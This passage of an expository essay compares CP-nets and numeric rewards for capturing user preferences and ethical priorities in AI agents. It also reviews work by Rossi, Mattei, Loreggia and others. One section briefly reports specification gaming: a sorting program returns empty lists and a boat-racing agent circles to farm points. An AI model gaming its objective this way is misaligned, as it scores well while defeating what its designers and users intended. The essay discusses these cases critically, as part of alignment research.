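| no view on a choice | leave the two outcomes uncompared | impossible, since two numbers are either equal or not |
| how much better one outcome is | needs degrees or utilities | the size of the gap |

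A reward function can express the first three rows because numbers can represent any complete ranking of a finite set of outcomes. The fourth row matters if the agent can ask questions. When two outcomes are uncompared, the agent can tell that it lacks information. If its reward is 5 for part A and 4 for part B, it will bring A without asking, even if the designer chose those numbers arbitrarily.

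Qualitative statements are also easier to correct. A manager who disagrees with the rule about overdue accounts can find it and change it. A person can read a handwritten reward function too, but to change one number they have to work out how it will weigh against all the others. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues) counts ease of inspection among the advantages of explicit preferences, and cites experiments suggesting that qualitative preferences may describe people more accurately when information is uncertain.

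Some wishes are beyond a reward function that considers each step separately. Suppose a robot paints two doors, one after the other, and the user wants them to match but doesn't mind whether they are red or blue. Let the reward depend only on which door the robot is painting and the colour it uses. Two red doors must earn more than a red door followed by a blue one:

r₁(red) + r₂(red) > r₁(red) + r₂(blue), so r₂(red) > r₂(blue)

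Two blue doors must also earn more than a blue door followed by a red one:

r₁(blue) + r₂(blue) > r₁(blue) + r₂(red), so r₂(blue) > r₂(red)

No numbers satisfy both conditions. The designer can solve this by making the second reward depend on the colour of the first door. This wish is hard to express in an acyclic CP-net, for the same reason as the wish of a diner who only wants the wine to match the food.

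Developers of language models often learn the reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to score answers in a way that fits their choices. A common assumption is that the chance of someone choosing answer x over answer y is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y))

Suppose people want tea when it rains and coffee when it is dry, and 30% of the comparisons are made in the rain. Coffee then wins 70% of the comparisons, so a reward model with no information about the weather will score coffee about 0.85 higher than tea, even in the rain. Adding the weather to the model's inputs solves this, much as adding a parent does in a CP-net. But the developer has to notice that the weather is missing, and without it the data look the same as if everyone mildly preferred coffee.

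Another approach is to list a separate reward for each value, such as one for speed and one for safety. This makes the trade-off visible, but if one plan is faster and another is safer, the agent cannot choose between them until somebody decides how much each value counts.

### Checking preferences against ethical priorities

An agent may have good reason not to follow a user's preferences, even when they are clear. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) argue that ethical principles rank possible decisions just as preferences do, so the same language might express both. Greene, Rossi and colleagues had already suggested CP-nets as a candidate in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*.

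*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), by Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable, develops this idea with two CP-nets, one for the person's preferences and one for the ethical priorities. Rossi and Mattei describe the procedure:

1. The agent measures the distance between the two networks.
2. If the distance is below a threshold, the agent follows the person's preferences.
3. Otherwise, it works through the person's preference ordering until it finds a decision that is an acceptable compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between decisions, determines what is acceptable.

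If the ethical network is acyclic and its tables are complete and strict, it has exactly one best outcome. Giving the network absolute priority would in that case leave no choice to be made by preference. The thresholds instead give the agent some freedom to depart from that outcome.

*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance between two CP-nets by comparing how they order every pair of outcomes. A pair adds 1 to the total if the networks order it in opposite ways, and 0 if they order it the same way or both leave it uncompared. If only one network orders the pair, it adds a penalty p, which is at least 0.5 and less than 1. The distance is the total divided by the number of pairs that at least one network orders, so it is always between 0 and 1.

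Suppose a patient prefers steak to fish and cake to fruit. The doctor also recommends steak over fish, because the patient needs iron, but recommends fruit over cake.

| Pair of meals | Patient's choice | Doctor's choice | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak and cake, steak and fruit | cake | fruit | 1 |
| fish and cake, fish and fruit | cake | fruit | 1 |
| steak and cake, fish and cake | steak | steak | 0 |
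| steak and fruit, fish and fruit | steak | steak | 0 |
| steak and cake, fish and fruit | steak and cake | uncompared | p |
| steak and fruit, fish and cake | uncompared | steak and fruit | p |

With p at 0.5, the total is 3 out of 6, a distance of 0.5.

This takes too long for large networks, so Loreggia and colleagues offer two approximations that work directly from the tables. The first is equivalent to putting each network's outcomes in a single ranking, taking the variables in the same order for both networks, and counting the pairs of outcomes that the two rankings order differently. The second counts the pairs that each differing row affects and doesn't need an order for the variables.

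In the example, the second approximation gives exactly 0.5. The first gives 1/3 if the main course comes before dessert in the order, and 2/3 if dessert comes first. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would follow the patient's preferences under one order and look for a compromise under the other, although neither the patient nor the doctor said which course mattered more.

Loreggia and colleagues lacked real data, so they tested the approximations on random CP-nets, 1,000 for each size from two to nine variables. For nine variables, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. When used to judge which of two networks was closer to a third, the first approximation was wrong about 9% of the time and the second about 13%.

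Even the exact distance counts disagreements regardless of how serious they are. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* gives the example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and run over certain small animals. Suppose that this driver's network and the ethical one cover twenty independent yes/no choices and differ only about the animals. The second approximation gives a distance of 1/20, so an agent with a threshold of 0.1 would follow the driver's preferences and run over the animals. The first approximation gives a distance just above one half if the choice about animals comes first in the order, and about one millionth if it comes last. A designer can't always put the most serious choices first, because the method requires every parent to come before its children.

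*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports that following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions as judged by the person's own preferences. This result measures how much the person gives up, not whether people would find the decisions ethical.

Later, *CPMetric* (2018) used a neural network to estimate the distance, and *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* used this method to judge whether a course of action is closer to the user's preferences or to the ethical constraints. The training data again came from randomly generated CP-nets, this time with three to seven variables. Few pairs of random CP-nets are almost identical or almost opposite, so the neural network had few examples of either. Loreggia and colleagues report that it was faster than the earlier approximation and still accurate. But the method loses some of the openness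 that made CP-nets attractive, since a user can read both sets of preferences but can't easily check the distance between them.

### Filling in a goal at run time

An instruction such as "order me something to eat" leaves the agent to choose what to order. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) calls this an abstract goal. Agents built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model can already accept abstract goals, but by default they choose the first option that fits. The paper's method lets them choose using conditional preferences instead, based on CP-nets and Nic Wilson's "whatever happens to" statements.

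Their example is an agent that can go to a French or an Italian restaurant and order one of two soups, two main courses and two wines. Its preferences include these:

- If it is already at a restaurant, it should order there.
- If it is not at a restaurant and the main course is meat, Italian is better.
- Fish is better in the French restaurant, and meat in the Italian one.
- Vegetable soup goes with fish, and fish soup with meat.
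- Red wine goes with vegetable soup, and white wine with fish soup.

| Choice | At the French restaurant, free to order anything | At home, asked for a meal with meat |
|---|---|---|
| restaurant | French | Italian |
| main course | fish | meat |
| soup | vegetable | fish |
| wine | red | white |

A preference can depend on anything the agent believes, such as where it is, as well as on other parts of the goal. In an ordinary CP-net, preferences about restaurants and main courses would form a cycle, because each choice affects the other. Here, the preferences about fish and meat apply only once the agent is in a restaurant, so it chooses where to go before considering them.

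With this flexibility, the preferences no longer form a fixed graph of parents and children, so the agent can't use the forward sweep. Instead, it compares every option with every other, which takes time proportional to nm² for n preferences and m options. With 20 preferences and ten yes/no choices, that is about 21 million checks in the worst case.

When comparing options, the program checks whether any single preference ranks another option higher, but does not chain preferences together. This is enough when every combination is available, because any meal that isn't the best can be improved by changing one course. But suppose the French restaurant offers only two set menus, one with vegetable soup, fish and red wine, and another with fish soup, meat and white wine. The first is better by a chain of three improving flips, but no single preference compares the two menus, so the program treats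 both as undominated and may order the worse one.

If the preferences contradict each other and no option is best, the agent chooses the first one that fits. This keeps the agent working, but the user may not find out that their preferences were inconsistent.

### When silence does not mean indifference

Boutilier's agent assumes that the user has stated all of their preferences. But people often leave preferences out because they take them for granted. A user who asks a robot for a part and does not mention the floor probably still minds if the robot scratches the floor.

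When no preference is stated, some CP-nets leave the outcomes incomparable instead of treating them as equally good. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses CP-nets for rules about what to do once another rule has been broken, as in Arabella's case. The community in its example has expressed no preferences about bobcats, so the outcomes form two groups, one with bobcats and one without, and no outcome in one group is ranked against any outcome in the other. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) uses such groups to keep a person's preferences at an airport separate from their preferences elsewhere.

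This works well for circumstances the agent can't change, because it never has to choose between the groups. But a robot can choose whether to scratch the floor. If the network contains no preferences about scratches, delivering the part with the floor clean and delivering it with the floor scratched are both undominated outcomes. An agent that accepts any undominated outcome may scratch the floor, just as an indifferent agent may. Leaving the outcomes uncompared still has an advantage, because a more careful agent could notice the gap and ask about it.

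Numerical objectives have the same problem. Rossi and Mattei list cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. One sorting program always returned an empty list, because its evaluation counted an empty list as sorted. An agent in a boat-racing game went in circles instead of racing, hitting the same targets repeatedly to raise its score.

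Qualitative preferences would have helped with these two cases to different degrees. A preference for sorted lists, all else being equal, compares only lists with the same contents. It doesn't rank an empty list above an unsorted full one, so it gives the program no reason to delete anything. But it doesn't rank the empty list below a sorted full one either, so the designer still has to say that the contents matter. In the boat race, the designer could have said "finish rather than not, however many targets you hit", and no number of targets would make up for failing to finish. A reward function can achieve this only if the bonus for finishing is larger than anything the boat could earn by circling. Either way, the designer has to realise that the boat can hit targets without finishing the race.

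Researchers who study side effects have tried the opposite assumption, that an agent should avoid changing things nobody mentioned. In a CP-net, this would mean giving each unmentioned variable a default preference for "unchanged" over "changed", which the user could override. The robot would then prefer not to scratch the floor.

It is difficult to decide what "unchanged" should mean. If it means "as things are now", the robot has a reason to undo what other people do, for example by putting back a chair that a colleague has just moved. If it means "as things would have been if the robot had done nothing", the chair can stay where the colleague put it. But when the robot delivers a part, it then has a reason to block the customer's payment, because the payment would not have happened without the delivery. The designer also needs a variable for each thing worth protecting, which brings back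 part of the burden that Boutilier wanted to remove.

Employment contracts have similar gaps, and economists call such contracts incomplete. No contract lists everything an employee must avoid breaking while carrying boxes, so law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. Some researchers have argued that AI objectives are incomplete in the same way. On this view, neither indifference nor a preference for leaving things alone is a good general assumption, because the right assumption depends on norms that the user and the agent share. A network of ethical priorities could supply some of those norms if the agent used it to fill gaps as well as to check what the user had said.

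OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the companies' language models should behave, fill many gaps by setting defaults that others may override. These defaults resemble Boutilier's defeasible preferences, since an instruction can replace a default without contradicting the document. In System Z, a more specific statement always takes priority over a general one, but in these documents priority also depends on who gives the instruction and whether they are allowed to change that default. A qualitative preference logic would need to record the source of each statement to capture this.

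### Variables, scale and the choice of target

A designer usually chooses the variables in a CP-net, and a user can't express a preference about something that has no variable. The choice of variables can even change which goals a person has, as Wellman and Doyle's raincoat example showed. One response is to let people teach by example. Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender that learns from parents which films their children may watch. A setting controls how far these limits override the ratings the system would otherwise try to maximise. The parents don't have to name the features that make a film unsuitable, but the system still describes each film by features somebody has chosen.

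Scale is a concern even for researchers who use CP-nets. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* gives the number of possible CP-nets as 488 for three yes/no variables, 481,776 for four and more than 5 × 10⁴⁰ for seven. This growth is a problem for a program that has to learn the right network or compare many networks. It matters less to a user writing a single network, because that work depends on the number of rows in the network's preference tables.

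Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, accept that symbolic methods, which reason with explicit rules, are inflexible and don't scale or perform well. Methods that learn from data can be very accurate, but they usually can't explain their choices and may violate norms missing from the data. Rossi and Loreggia suggest combining the two, inspired by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. A slow symbolic system would handle new problems, and its solutions would become training examples for a fast learned one.

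They leave open whether the fast system would eventually make the slow one unnecessary. They note that in people, slow thinking also checks whether fast, intuitive choices are ethical. An agent that kept only the fast system would lose that check and the written preferences that a user could read and correct.

A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. It proposes that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, a user might want an assistant to help mislead a supplier when the standards for assistants forbid it. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li,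 2026) also questions the common assumption that a system aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values.

This objection applies more to what an ordering represents than to the logic. Boutilier allowed his ordering to represent moral acceptability as well as personal utility, and the ethical CP-nets already use it that way. The rules for an assistant could have conditions, exceptions and fallbacks whether they came from one user or from a public agreement.

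Rossi and Mattei ask who should set the ethical boundary, given that principles differ between cultures and change over time. One way to combine several people's CP-nets is to vote on one variable at a time, starting with the parents. Loreggia and colleagues justify this method for yes/no variables and networks that share an order. They show that the winner is the best outcome in the network people would share if their networks were changed as little as possible to make them all agree, with change measured by the first approximation of distance.

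Voting on each issue separately can still produce an outcome nobody wanted. Suppose three people are deciding whether an office assistant may read calendars, send emails and make purchases. Each wants to forbid a different one and allow the other two. Every permission then passes by two votes to one, so the assistant may do all three. If they were concerned about the assistant's total power, they could not express that through separate votes.

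Preferences may also change as people use a system. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, especially with technologies that adapt to them. They therefore propose guiding how preferences develop over time instead of treating them as a fixed target. A CP-net can record a change when the user edits a row, but it cannot represent why the preference changed. If an agent keeps offering tea until its user prefers tea, the new row is the same as if the user had come to prefer tea independently.
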